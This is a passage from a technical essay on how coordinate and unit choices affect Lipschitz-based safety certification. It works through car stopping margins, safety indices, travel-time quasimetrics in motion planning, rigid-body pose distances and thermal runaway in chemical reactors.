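Every real car has a top speed, so L is finite, but the fastest states determine its value even for slow ones. A car at 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall has a margin of 10 m. If L has to cover speeds up to 60 m/s, the certified ball allows a change of only 0.83 m in position or 0.83 m/s in speed. If stopping distance replaces speed as the coordinate, the ball allows the car to be 7.07 m closer to the wall or to have 7.07 m more stopping distance, which corresponds to a speed of 21.7 m/s.

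Stopping distance is proportional to kinetic energy, the coordinate that gave an infinite constant near standstill in the first car example. It avoids that problem here because the margin shrinks with the square of speed, whereas the risk in the first example rose in proportion to speed. A delay in the brakes makes the constant infinite again. If the brakes respond only after one second, the car covers another v metres, and this extra distance is proportional to the square root of s, which has an infinite slope at standstill. Using the full stopping distance, including the delay, as the coordinate restores the constant to √2. At 20 m/s that distance is 60 m.

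*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) argues that Lipschitz continuity is a fairly general assumption for safety because many physical dependencies are sufficiently continuous. Its example is a cost based on the distance between vehicles, which changes gradually with position but describes only the present moment. A car 50 m from a wall at 30 m/s has not yet collided, but it will, because it needs 90 m to stop. (The paper uses a separate total cost to decide which actions are safe.) Once the cost has to cover what happens next, speed and the choice of coordinates also matter.

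### The same car on a wet road

The good coordinate contains a, the car's greatest deceleration, which depends on the road. If rain halves a to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s and 180 m from 30 m/s. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, its margin falls from 10 m to −30 m.

The true stopping distance is still proportional to v², so a program can keep computing s with the dry value if it uses a larger constant L. If a₀ is the assumed deceleration and a the true one, L is √(1 + (a₀/a)²), which is 2.24 on the wet road. A program that keeps using √2 has failed to convert the constant. For example, a test on the wet road might show that a car travelling at 20 m/s stops with 10 m to spare if it starts braking 90 m from the wall. The program would then certify 21.7 m/s at the same distance, although the car needs 94.1 m to stop from that speed.

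Mechanics therefore gives the form of the coordinate, but someone has to measure the braking deceleration a or assume a lower bound for it. A low bound is safe but overcautious. For example, a car that always assumes 2.5 m/s² keeps twice the necessary distance on a dry road.

### Safety indices and a constant in seconds

Many controllers use a simpler rule that is linear in speed. A safety index is a number that the controller tries to keep at or below zero. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use the index

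φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k · ḋ,

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed and ḋ the rate at which d changes. The designer chooses σ, n and k. With σ = 0 and n = 1, as in their main theorem, the index is at or below zero when

d ≥ d_min + k · (closing speed).

If d is in metres, k must be in seconds, and each metre per second of velocity counts as a fixed k metres of distance. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) uses the same form for a vehicle that can steer. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) similarly requires a car following another to keep a gap of at least its own speed multiplied by a constant time, called the headway.

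With d_min = 0, a k of 3 seconds covers the car's stopping distance at speeds up to 30 m/s, but it does not keep the index from rising. At 30 m/s, the rule requires 90 m, which is exactly the stopping distance. If the car brakes at full force from there, after one second it is 62.5 m from the wall at 25 m/s, and the rule requires 75 m. The index has risen above zero and no available control could have prevented it, although the car will still stop in time. To keep the index from rising, braking must reduce the required distance at least as fast as the car approaches the wall. This means k · a ≥ v, so k must be at least v/a, or 6 seconds at 30 m/s. The required distance is then 180 m at 30 m/s, twice what the car needs to stop, and 60 m at 10 m/s, six times what it needs.

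The constant k must therefore equal the margin's exchange rate between position and velocity at the highest speed. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) reports a related effect for a car following another under the headway rule, where the range of provably safe controller settings narrows to a single line as the maximum speed rises.

The theorem by Zhao and colleagues gives much the same requirement for k. For each state on a grid, they add a small required decrease in the index to the distance lost in one time step, then divide the sum by the improvement in ḋ that a good control achieves. They reduce the denominator to allow for the gaps in the grid and for errors in the learned model. Without these corrections and the required decrease, the ratio for the car is v/a.

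However, they also require k to be greater than 1, a bare number. If time is in seconds, k must exceed one second, and if it is in minutes, k must exceed one minute, which would keep a car at 30 m/s at least 1,800 m from the wall. The 1 comes from their Lipschitz bound for the index, which for n = 1 is

L_φ = max{1, k} · (L_d + L_ḋ).

Here L_d and L_ḋ limit how fast the distance and its rate of change can vary with the state. Requiring k > 1 allows k to replace the maximum. The bound holds in any unit of time, but L_d + k · L_ḋ is also a valid bound, is never larger, and has consistent units.

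The theorem was tested on a simulated robot arm with two joints and a wall one metre from its base. The method produced a k of 2.54, and with this value every sampled state had a control that satisfied the safety condition. With a k of 0.1, many sampled states had none. The grid behind this result also mixes units, since every state had to lie within 0.174 of a grid point in a distance that adds radians to radians per second. The joints moved at no more than 0.1 radians per second, so the difference between rest and full speed added less than 0.174 to the distance.

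The exponent n could correct the shape of the rule. With n = 1/2, d_min = 0 and k = 1/√(2a), the condition becomes √d ≥ v/√(2a), which is exactly the stopping rule. But the slope of √d is infinite at the wall, and so is the Lipschitz bound for the index.

Some cruise control rules include the braking distance directly. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes one that includes the change in the gap while the car brakes at full force to match the speed of the car ahead. A state counts as safe only if such braking succeeds from it, so the rule also depends on the car's maximum deceleration. The choice of coefficients for a safety index likewise depends on the machine's dynamics, and *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) is about adjusting them while the machine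 runs.

### Travel time as a distance

The stopping margin applies only to one car and one wall. A more general distance between two states is the least time, or the least amount of some other quantity, needed to get from one to the other. The machine's dynamics then determine how position trades against speed.

This distance is a quasimetric, so it can differ by direction. It is zero from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality because a trip through a third state is one of the possible trips, so the fastest trip can't take longer. A car that is moving at 10 m/s and can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s² needs 0.9 seconds to get to a point 10 m ahead and be moving at 10 m/s there. Getting from the second state back to the first takes 8.9 seconds, because the car has to stop, reverse past its goal and build up speed again. The Euclidean distance between the two states, with position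 in metres and velocity in metres per second, is 10 in both directions.

*The ideal distance function* (LaValle, 2020), a page in an online textbook on motion planning, defines the ideal distance from one state to another as the optimal cost of getting there. LaValle calls this idea "somewhat disturbing" because computing the distance means solving the planning problem it was supposed to help with. Practical methods therefore approximate it, for instance by ignoring obstacles.

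Much of the evidence comes from rapidly exploring random trees, or RRTs, a family of planning programs. An RRT stores states the machine can reach. It repeatedly picks a random target, finds the nearest stored state and tries to extend the tree from there. LaValle and Kuffner, who developed the method, argued that an ideal distance that could be computed quickly would remove the main obstacles to exploring states that include speed as well as position.

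Glassman and Tedrake, in *A Quadratic Regulator-Based Heuristic for Rapidly Exploring State Space*, illustrate the problem with a sliding brick. Two states are the same Euclidean distance from a target, but the brick is moving towards the target in one and away from it in the other. They replaced Euclidean distance with an approximate cost that adds travel time to a penalty on force, and compared how much of the state space the search trees covered with each measure. Coverage improved for the brick and for a pendulum. It didn't improve significantly for a pole on a cart or for a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, probably because the approximation gets worse for more complicated dynamics. They also tuned the penalty on force for the best coverage but gave all coordinates equal weight in the Euclidean distance, which favoured the new method.

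In *LQR-RRT∗*, Perez, Platt and colleagues used a similar cost both to find near states and to steer between them. Their program swung up a pendulum and the same kind of double pendulum, while attempts with Euclidean distance ran out of memory on both tasks. The cost still contains weights, because it adds the squares of angles, angular velocities and torque. The pendulum reached the top in three swings with a low weight on torque, but took many more with a weight 50 times higher.

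Pure travel time needs no such weights. *Bang-Bang Boosting of RRTs* (LaValle, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) calculates it exactly for vehicles that can accelerate independently along each axis. The fastest trip along one axis is full acceleration in one direction, then full acceleration in the other. Plotted as position against speed, both parts are parabolas, like the boundary of the car's stopping margin. Over 1,000 runs, a planner based on this time planned in an average of 0.017 seconds, compared with 27.0 seconds for an older planner whose weighted Euclidean distance counted speed 17.32 times as much as position. Only part of this gain comes from the change of distance measure, because the new planner could also steer exactly to a chosen state, while the old one applied constant accelerations for fixed periods.

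*Distance function issues*, another page of the textbook, says weighted Euclidean distances are good enough for many hard planning problems, but reports dramatic improvements from distances that exploit a particular system's properties.

### Learning travel times from data

Without a formula for the dynamics, an agent can estimate travel times from recorded movements. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) points out that the triangle inequality holds for such estimates as well as for optimal times. An earlier method, QRL, pushes states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance covered by each recorded step to at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states then can't exceed the number of steps on the shortest recorded route between them.

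Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, add information to a learned distance about what the machine can do over several steps. A car can't move directly sideways, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse. In their simplified model, such a sequence lasting time τ shifts the car sideways by τ²/16. They estimate the reachable movements from data and use these estimates to limit how steeply the learned distance may change. In the largest of three mazes with a simulated car, their agent reached 60 percent of its goals. The best competing method reached 40 percent, and one that assumes equal speed in all directions reached 13 percent. Someone still had to choose which coordinates the learned distance would use.

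The sideways movement also shows that travel time can't be a bi-Lipschitz replacement for ordinary distance. Shifting the car a hundredth as far takes a tenth of the time, so the time per unit of distance grows without limit as the shift shrinks. Driving straight from rest to rest scales the same way, taking 0.89 seconds for one metre and 0.089 seconds for one centimetre at 5 m/s². *Regularity of the minimum time and of viscosity solutions* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind, in which travel time grows at most like a root of the distance.

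If speeds and accelerations have limits, a risk with a finite constant in metres and metres per second also has a finite constant per second of travel, but the reverse isn't always true. However, using travel time makes the balls smaller. Around a stationary car, halving the radius in seconds shrinks the ball's area to an eighth, while halving the radius in a weighted norm shrinks it to a quarter. Certifying such states with a small tolerance therefore takes more examples.

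### Whether travel time measures danger

The travel time to a hazard does not show whether a machine can still avoid it. Consider two cars that can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The first is parked 10 m from a wall, and the second is 85 m from the wall and moving toward it at 30 m/s. The parked car could reach the wall in 2.0 seconds and the moving car in 2.4, so travel time ranks the parked car as in more danger. But the parked car can stay where it is, while the moving car will hit the wall at 7 m/s even with full braking.

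Two states can also be close in travel time but very different in danger. A car 91 m from the wall at 30 m/s has a margin of 1 m. If it coasts for a tenth of a second, the margin falls to −2 m and a crash is unavoidable. If it brakes fully instead, the margin stays at 1 m until it stops, because each metre travelled shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The first and last states of braking are six seconds apart but have the same margin.

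The margin has a finite Lipschitz constant in travel time if the car's speed is limited. A car limited to 30 m/s can lose almost 60 m of margin per second, so a margin of 10 m certifies only states that the car can reach within a sixth of a second. Because the bound has to allow for full acceleration towards the wall, it does not cover most of the braking manoeuvre that would keep the car safe.

Yamada and colleagues recorded how often their simulated robots touched the walls, and their results give some evidence that reaching goals and avoiding obstacles are different skills. In a large maze with a four-legged robot that had learned from exploratory data, the best competing method reached 92 percent of its goals and touched a wall in 5 percent of time steps. Their method reached 83 percent and touched a wall in 1 percent. It includes a term that discourages movement out through the walls,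 which may explain the lower contact rate. Touching a wall did no lasting harm in these mazes, so nothing would make the learned distance penalize it more than a delay.

The time needed to return is a better guide to catastrophe. Once the car's margin is negative, no manoeuvre can bring it back to a safe state, so the return time is infinite. An agent that measures distance by the longer of the two travel times, out or back, would place every such state infinitely far away and never certify it. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover that followed a similar rule, avoiding places from which it could not return.

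This rule also excludes harmless states. For example, a car that rolls down a high kerb into an empty car park may be unable to get back up. And the agent can only tell that the return time is infinite if it knows how the car brakes and where the wall is.

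## A rigid body: adding distances moved to angles turned

The car in the last section could only drive straight at the wall. A ladder, a drone or a tool in a robot's hand can also turn, and turning can cause a collision as easily as moving forward. Adding angles to distances requires a factor that converts radians to metres, which depends on the body's size and shape, just as the factor that converted the car's speed to metres depended on its brakes. The factor for radians therefore changes whenever a robot picks up something longer.

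### A length that converts angles

A body's pose is its position and orientation taken together. To write a pose as numbers, an engineer attaches one set of axes to the room (the fixed frame) and another to the body (the body frame). The engineer then records where the body frame's origin is and how its axes are turned. If the origin moves by b metres between two poses and the body turns by θ radians, the obvious distance is

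d = √[b² + (ℓθ)²],

where ℓ, the characteristic length, is the number of metres that one radian counts for. A program that squares and adds the raw numbers sets ℓ to 1 m if positions are in metres and to 1 mm if they are in millimetres.

Di Gregorio (2023), in *Metrics proposed for measuring the distance between two rigid-body poses*, describes a test by Rico-Martinez and Duffy. A square plate either turns by 5° or moves by about 6.2 times the length of its side, and a sensible distance should rate the move as much larger. If the sides are 1 m long, the move is about 6.2 m, and the turn counts as 0.087 m when ℓ is 1 m. Recording positions in kilometres and adding the raw numbers makes ℓ 1 km, so the turn counts as 87 m, about 14 times the move.

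No single ℓ suits all bodies. Di Gregorio cites a proof that if one movement involves a larger turn than another, some large enough body travels farther in the first. Park's *Distance Metrics on the Rigid-Body Motions with Applications to Mechanism Design* (1995) gives a more basic reason for having to choose ℓ, which is that physical space has no natural length scale, so every distance between poses depends on a chosen one.

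### Why no distance can ignore both frames

Ideally, the distance between two poses would not depend on where the engineer put the axes. But any distance that is computed from the recorded numbers alone and changes continuously with the pose must depend on the choice of at least one of the two frames, the one fixed in the world or the one attached to the body.

Suppose there were such a rule, and a box turns by 0.001 radians about a vertical axis 1 km away, which moves it by 1 m. A second engineer, who puts the origins of both frames on that axis, records that the origin stays where it is and the axes turn by 0.001 radians. The first engineer would record the same numbers for a box that turned on the spot, so the rule must give both movements the same distance.

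Now put the axis 1,000 km away, so that a turn of 0.000001 radians moves the box by 1 m, and continue in this way. The turn on the spot shrinks to nothing, and its distance shrinks to zero. The box still moves 1 m each time, and its movement comes ever closer to a pure shift of 1 m. By continuity, the distance for that shift must be zero, although the two poses are different, and no metric allows this. (A rule that puts any two different poses exactly 1 apart does ignore both frames, but it makes no pose near any other.)

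In the language of group theory, rigid movements form a group called SE(3). A change of the fixed frame multiplies every pose on the left by some element of the group, and a change of the body frame multiplies it on the right. If neither affects d, then for all movements g and h

d(1, ghg⁻¹) = d(g⁻¹, hg⁻¹) = d(1, h),

where 1 stands for no movement. Let h be a turn by θ about an axis through the origin and g a shift by D at right angles to that axis. Then ghg⁻¹ is the same turn about an axis at distance D, and it moves the origin by 2D · sin(θ/2). Keeping that product at 1 m while θ goes to zero gives the contradiction.

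A distance that does not depend on the choice of either frame is called bi-invariant. *On Well-Defined Kinematic Metric Functions* (Lin and Burdick, 2000) credits Loncaric and Park with the first results of this kind. The same condition can be applied to velocities. If a body moves with velocity v and turns with angular velocity ω, the only quadratic expressions that meet it have the form α|ω|² + 2β(ω · v), with constants α and β. Both terms are zero for a body that moves without turning, so the expression gives it the same value as a body at rest.

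*SE(3) diffusion model with application to protein backbone generation* (2023) uses this algebra to rule out a bi-invariant metric and then sets all the weights to one. As a result, the unit the program uses to store positions acts as ℓ.

### What remains possible

The formula with ℓ is left-invariant, meaning the choice of fixed frame doesn't affect it. Turning the axes of the body frame has no effect either, but moving its origin does. If a 4 m ladder turns by 0.1 radians about its foot and ℓ is 1 m, the distance is 0.10 m with the origin at the foot, 0.22 m with it at the middle and 0.41 m with it at the tip.

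Lin and Burdick show that the choice of origin can reverse a decision. They compare two ways of clamping a triangular part while a drill twists it. The part turns by the same small angle δ in both clamps, but about points a distance a apart. With the origin at the point the part turns about in the first clamp, the displacement is δℓ in the first clamp and δ√(ℓ² + a²) in the second, so the first clamp seems better. Moving the origin to the other point swaps the two values, and the second clamp seems better.

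They resolve this by using the greatest speed of any point of the part, which gives δa for the first clamp and 2δa for the second, wherever the origin is. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that use only the recorded numbers. The greatest speed also depends on a list of the body's points, and an engineer who moves the body frame has to rewrite that list. (Di Gregorio calls such distances bi-invariant, while Lin and Burdick keep the word for the stricter property.)

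Lin and Burdick add that left invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a well-defined distance. They advise against right-invariant distances, which don't depend on the body frame but do depend on the fixed one, and so would change when the observer moved.

Left invariance also leaves many weights free to choose. *Roto-Translation Invariant Metrics on Position-Orientation Space* (2025) considers a simpler object, a point with a direction, and finds five free weights where earlier work had claimed three. For a rigid body, the weights form a symmetric 6×6 matrix with 21 independent entries.

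### The dispute over mixed units in robotics

Engineers encountered the problem when they wanted robots to control force and motion together. A robot wiping a window, for example, has to control how hard it presses on the glass and how it moves along it. One method for doing this is called hybrid control. Early versions separated force from motion by treating lists of three linear and three angular velocities as ordinary vectors and checking which were perpendicular.

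Whether two such lists are perpendicular depends on the unit of length. Suppose one motion goes forward at 1 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, and another goes backward at 1 m/s while turning at the same rate. In metres, multiplying matching entries and adding gives −1 + 1 = 0, so the lists are perpendicular. In centimetres, the sum is −10,000 + 1 = −9,999, and the lists point in almost opposite directions.

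Duffy called the practice a fallacy in the title of a 1990 paper. According to Liu and Li (2002), in *A Unified Geometric Approach to Modeling and Control of Constrained Mechanical Systems*, Loncaric and Duffy showed that this product depends on the choice of coordinates and has no physical meaning. A sound alternative is to multiply force by velocity and torque by angular velocity. Both products are in watts, so they can be added. Liu and Li pair forces with motions in this way, and use kinetic energy when they need to compare two motions.

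Manipulability, which describes how easily a robot's hand can move in different directions, has the same problem. It is often expressed as a ratio between the easiest direction and the hardest. If one is a straight-line movement and the other a turn, the ratio depends on the unit of length. Northwestern University's textbook page *Manipulability* therefore separates the linear and angular parts.

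Doty, Melchiorri and Bonivento (1993) traced such errors to a standard tool, the Moore–Penrose inverse. When many joint motions produce the same motion of a robot's tip, this inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared joint speeds. If some joints turn and others slide, the sum mixes units.

In *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems*, Zhang and Uhlmann (2018) simulated an arm with two turning joints and one sliding joint. The tip had to move at a fixed velocity for a tenth of a second. They ran the same task in metres and in centimetres, converting every length correctly. The first two rows of the table follow from their formulas at the starting position, and the last two are the final angles they report.

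| | Metres | Centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding joint at the start | 1.54 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| First turning joint at the start | 0.49 rad/s | 18.6 rad/s |
| First joint angle at the end | 27.4° | 22.1° |
| Second joint angle at the end | 29.5° | 38.1° |

When distance is measured in centimetres, sliding at 1 cm/s counts as much as turning at 1 radian per second, so the program swings the joints instead of sliding. With the original time steps the tip left its track, so the steps had to be ten times shorter. The tip then ended in the right place, but the arm behind it took up different space, which matters if somebody is standing there.

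Zhang and Uhlmann then used a unit-consistent inverse that Uhlmann had developed. It rescales the rows and columns of the matrix that relates joint speeds to tip speed until the product of the nonzero entries in each row and each column has absolute value 1. It then takes the Moore–Penrose inverse of the rescaled matrix and undoes the rescaling. A change of units only changes the scale factors, so the arm moved identically in metres and centimetres.

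The unit-consistent inverse is not consistent under rotation of the axes. Demby's, Uhlmann and DeSouza (2023), in *Choosing the Correct Generalized Inverse for the Numerical Solution*, tested six arms in units from metres to millimetres. On an arm whose joint axes were all parallel, the Moore–Penrose inverse gave the same path in every unit, but the unit-consistent one did not. An arm with five joints needed a mixture of the two because of the rotation problem.

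Even a correct mixture guarantees only that the units don't affect the motion. The rescaling depends on the arm's geometry at that moment and doesn't account for what the arm might hit.

### Three ways to set the conversion

An engineer can choose a characteristic length by hand, derive the conversion from the body's mass, or measure how far the body's points move.

The simplest method is to choose ℓ by hand. Brégier, Devernay and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance*, mention a common choice, which puts the origin at the body's centre and sets ℓ to its greatest radius. A point can move farther than the resulting distance, although they call it an upper bound. If a ball of 5 cm radius rolls forward by 5 mm, it turns by 0.1 radians and the formula gives 7.1 mm, but the point on top moves 10 mm. The plain sum b + ℓθ is an upper bound.

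The kinetic-energy metric uses the body's mass and inertia to convert between angles and distances. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the average squared speed of the body's matter. For small movements, the corresponding distance is the root-mean-square distance that the matter travels. Ten measurable numbers determine all 21 weights: the mass, the three coordinates of the centre of mass and the six moments of inertia.

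*Geometric Visual Servo Via Optimal Transport* (2025), a paper on guiding robots by camera, adopts this metric because no bi-invariant one exists. For larger movements, Brégier and colleagues know of no general formula for the resulting distance, and the 2025 paper uses an approximation.

The third method uses the greatest displacement of any point of the body. The table compares the methods for a uniform 4 m ladder turned 0.1 radians about its foot and a solid ball of 5 cm radius turned by the same angle about its centre.

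| Distance | Ladder | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic length 1 m, origin at the ladder's foot or the ball's centre | 0.10 m | 100 mm |
| Kinetic energy | 0.23 m | 3.2 mm |
| Greatest displacement of any point | 0.40 m | 5 mm |

With a fixed length of 1 m, the two turns count as equal, although the ladder's tip moves 80 times as far as the ball's surface. The other two methods give the turns different distances because they take into account the body being turned.

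They also depend on the axis a body turns about. Brégier and colleagues compute the root-mean-square displacement of a body's surface. For a full-size model of the Eiffel Tower, a 15° turn about one axis through its centre of mass gives 9.2 m, and the same turn about another gives 18.9 m. One radian therefore corresponds to about 35 m for the first axis and 72 m for the second, so a single ℓ would be wrong for at least one of them.

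They prefer the root mean square displacement to the greatest displacement because it is easier to compute. Each pose of a body without symmetries becomes a point with 12 coordinates, and the Euclidean distance between two points equals the root mean square displacement between the poses. Standard programs can then find the nearest stored pose quickly, which an agent needs to do if it asks for help in unfamiliar states.

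### Which distance tracks collisions

A body's clearance is the gap between it and the nearest fixed obstacle. If no point of the body moves more than a distance r, no point gets more than r closer to an obstacle, so the clearance falls by at most r. Suppose the safety value is the clearance and the distance measure is the greatest displacement of any point of the body. Then the Lipschitz constant L is at most 1 for every body and in every unit of length, so it doesn't have to be estimated from data.

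An agent that knows it has 0.3 m of clearance can certify every pose in which each point of the body has moved less than 0.3 m. This allows the ladder to turn about its foot by any angle less than 0.075 radians (4.3°) and the ball to turn on the spot by any angle.

The route between two close poses can still be dangerous. A ladder that turns full circle about its foot ends at distance zero from its starting pose, but its tip sweeps a circle 8 m across. The agent therefore has to keep every pose along the route inside the certified region.

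The kinetic-energy metric needs a larger constant. For small movements of the uniform ladder, no point moves more than twice the kinetic-energy distance, so the constant L is 2. If the ladder weighs 10 kg and someone fixes a 90 kg block to its foot, turning it by 0.1 radians about the foot still moves the tip by 0.4 m, but the kinetic-energy distance falls from 0.23 m to 0.07 m because most of the mass does not move. For the ladder's own clearance, L rises to 5.5. With 0.3 m of clearance, an agent that still used L = 2 would certify a turn that moves the tip by 0.82 m.

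The root mean square over a body's surface has the same defect, because a thin pole adds little surface. Di Gregorio notes that a limit on average displacement also limits the greatest displacement, but by an amount that is hard to evaluate. The greatest displacement accounts for the pole's tip, however light or thin the pole is, provided the model of the body includes the tip. When a robot's hand picks up the ladder, the list of points has to include points on the ladder. Otherwise, the greatest displacement calculated for a turn of 0.1 radians will still be no more than the hand's own few millimetres.

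The greatest displacement can also be too cautious. A ball that turns on the spot moves its surface points without coming any closer to anything. Brégier and colleagues avoid this by treating poses that look identical as the same pose and taking the smallest displacement between any two poses. This is correct for collisions with a smooth ball, but it gives a circular saw blade modelled as a smooth disc the same pose whether or not it is spinning.

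Some dangers depend on orientation and hardly at all on clearance. If a knife with a blade 3 cm wide turns 90° about an axis running lengthwise through the middle of the blade, no point moves more than about 2 cm, but the edge may then face someone's hand. Tipping a cup of hot coffee 10 cm high and 8 cm wide by 60° about its centre spills the coffee, yet the greatest displacement of any point on the cup is 6.4 cm, the same as when the cup slides 6.4 cm across a table without spilling.

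A separate limit on tilt would cover the cup without converting radians to metres. But the limit matters only when the cup is full, and the pose doesn't show whether it is.

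## A chemical reactor: temperature on different scales

An extra metre per second adds more to a fast car's stopping distance than to a slow car's. In a chemical reactor, the effect of an extra kelvin also depends on the reactor's state, because heat speeds up reactions and many reactions give off heat. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the temperature rises faster and faster. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can burst a reactor.

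### Equal steps in kelvins

According to the Arrhenius law, the rate k of a reaction depends on temperature as

k = A · e^(−E/(RT)),

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant and A is a constant of the reaction. The activation energy E is the energy that molecules need in order to react. E/R is a temperature, and in the examples below it is 10,000 K, a realistic value.

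Warming this reaction from 300 to 310 K makes it 2.9 times as fast, while warming it from 600 to 610 K makes it only 1.3 times as fast. But the reaction runs 17 million times as fast at 600 K as at 300 K, so the second step adds about 2.8 million times as much heat per second as the first. If each plant's cooling is sized for its normal temperature, however, the step at 300 K is more dangerous, because it nearly triples the heat that the cooling has to remove.

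### Runaway in Semenov's model

In *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion* (1942), the chemist Nikolay Semenov worked out when runaway begins by comparing the heat a reaction produces with the heat that escapes through the vessel's walls. The heat produced rises exponentially with the temperature T of the contents, while the heat lost is proportional to T − T₀, where T₀ is the temperature of the walls.

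If the curve crosses the line, the contents warm up to the lower crossing and stay there. Warmer walls move the line to the right until it only touches the curve. If the walls are warmer still, the reaction makes more heat than escapes at every temperature, and the contents run away.

Where the line touches the curve, the two have the same height and the same slope. The slope of the heat made is its height times E/(RT²), and the slope of the heat lost is its height divided by T − T₀. Hence

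T − T₀ = RT²/E.

If we use the wall temperature on the right-hand side of the equation, the critical excess is 9 K at 300 K and 36 K at 600 K. Solving the equation exactly gives 9.6 K and 41 K. The next table follows one vessel whose cooling is only just sufficient when the walls are at 300 K. As in Semenov's model, we assume that the reaction uses up hardly any material.

| Wall temperature | Contents settle at | Excess |
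|---|---|---|
| 291 K | 292.4 K | 1.4 K |
| 295 K | 297.6 K | 2.6 K |
| 299 K | 304.7 K | 5.7 K |
| 300 K | 309.6 K | 9.6 K |
| 301 K | no temperature | – |

Between 291 and 295 K, each extra kelvin at the walls raises the contents' settled temperature by 1.3 K, but the last kelvin before runaway raises it by 4.9 K. Close to the critical point, the settled temperature's distance from its critical value shrinks like the square root of the wall temperature's distance from its own critical value. The settled temperature therefore has an infinite Lipschitz constant in the wall temperature, even without counting the abrupt change at the critical point.

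The quantity RT²/E is a natural unit of temperature for the reaction, because warming by one unit speeds the reaction up by a factor of roughly e, or 2.7. However, the unit grows with the square of the temperature, and calculating it requires the activation energy E.

Semenov also expressed the condition for runaway by comparing the time the vessel takes to reduce a temperature difference to 1/e of its initial value with the time the reaction would take at its initial speed. Suppose a mixture would warm by 200 K if it reacted completely without cooling. To avoid runaway, the reaction time must be at least 60 times the cooling time at 300 K, but only 15 times at 600 K.

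The ratio of these times, multiplied by the 200 K and divided by RT₀²/E, is a dimensionless group. Its critical value is 1/e, whereas the groups for the aircraft wing came without one. *Thermo-kinetic explosions* (2020) lists the critical values of a related group for vessels that lose heat only by conduction: 0.88 between parallel plates, 2.00 in a cylinder and 3.32 in a sphere. Moving fluid also carries heat in most real systems, so these values are only a guide.

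The natural unit stops being useful at very high temperatures. Semenov's equation has no solution once T₀ exceeds E/(4R), which is 2,500 K here, and the sharp boundary between safe and runaway disappears. *Thermal explosions and the disappearance of criticality at small activation energies* finds a similar limit for a slab that conducts heat. In natural units, the critical temperature excess at the slab's centre is nearly four times the classical value just before the boundary disappears.

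### Three coordinates for temperature

An engineer can describe the same reactor by its temperature T, by the reciprocal 1/T or by the logarithm of the reaction rate. The logarithm equals ln A − (E/R) · (1/T), so it is linear in 1/T. Adding up small temperature steps, each measured in the natural unit at that temperature, gives the change in the logarithm. By this measure, the step from 300 to 310 K is 1.08 units long and the step from 600 to 610 K is 0.27.

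Suppose the engineer wants to know the heat production everywhere between 300 and 600 K from measurements at a few test points. The tolerance may be fixed, here at a tenth of the heat production at 600 K, or relative, here about 10 percent of the heat production at each temperature. In the table, L for the fixed tolerance is in units of the heat production at 600 K, while L for the relative tolerance applies to the logarithm of the heat production.

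| Coordinate | L, fixed tolerance | Test points | L, relative tolerance | Test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.028 per K | 42 | 0.111 per K | 167 |
| Reciprocal of temperature | 10,000 K | 84 | 10,000 K | 84 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 1 | 84 | 1 | 84 |

Temperature needs half as many points as the other coordinates for the fixed tolerance and twice as many for the relative one. The logarithm wastes points on cold states when the tolerance is fixed. Of its 84 points, 72 lie below 527 K, where the reaction makes less than a tenth of the heat it makes at 600 K. Temperature wastes points on hot states when the tolerance is relative, because the constant has to cover the steep relative rise at 300 K. Heat production would be the best coordinate for the fixed tolerance and would need only five points, but using it requires being able to calculate it, which would make the tests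 unnecessary.

The reciprocal has the advantage that its distances don't depend on the activation energy. But the engineer still needs the activation energy to find L and work out how far apart the test points may be.

In all three coordinates, the heat production has a finite Lipschitz constant over all temperatures, because the Arrhenius rate levels off towards A. As a function of temperature, it is steepest at E/(2R), or 5,000 K. The logarithm of the heat production has no finite Lipschitz constant in temperature, because its slope per kelvin, E/(RT²), rises from 0.11 at 300 K to 11 at 30 K and grows without limit near absolute zero. In either of the other coordinates, its slope is constant. Changing from temperature to its reciprocal is bi-Lipschitz between 300 and 600 K, but not on a range that extends to absolute zero.

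### The zero point and the size of the degree

The distance between two temperatures is the same in Celsius and kelvin, as in the cold store earlier. Fahrenheit degrees are smaller, so a constant of 0.111 per kelvin becomes 0.062 per degree Fahrenheit. A safety margin is a difference between temperatures, so converting it depends only on the size of the degree. If someone converts a margin of 100 °F with the formula for thermometer readings, which also shifts the zero, they get 38 °C instead of the correct 56 °C.

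Reciprocals and logarithms of temperature require an absolute scale. A program that uses Celsius values in the Arrhenius law will calculate that warming from 27 to 37 °C speeds up the reaction by a factor of 3 × 10⁴³ instead of 2.9.

The zero point can also affect a distance when variables are normalised. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) divide a polymer reactor's temperature by 350 K and its concentrations by 100 kg/m³. A temperature change of 10 K then counts as 0.029, the same as a concentration change of 2.9 kg/m³. In Celsius, 350 K is 77 °C, and dividing by 77 would make the same temperature change count as 0.13. Dividing by the width of the operating range avoids this, because the width doesn't depend on the zero point.

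Chemists often express a safety margin as a fixed number of degrees. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* describes a general rule to stay at least 100 °C below the onset of a known heat-producing reaction. The reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida, which exploded in 2007, routinely ran at about 190 °C. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a second, unintended reaction began above 390 °F (199 °C), and a cooling failure started the runaway.

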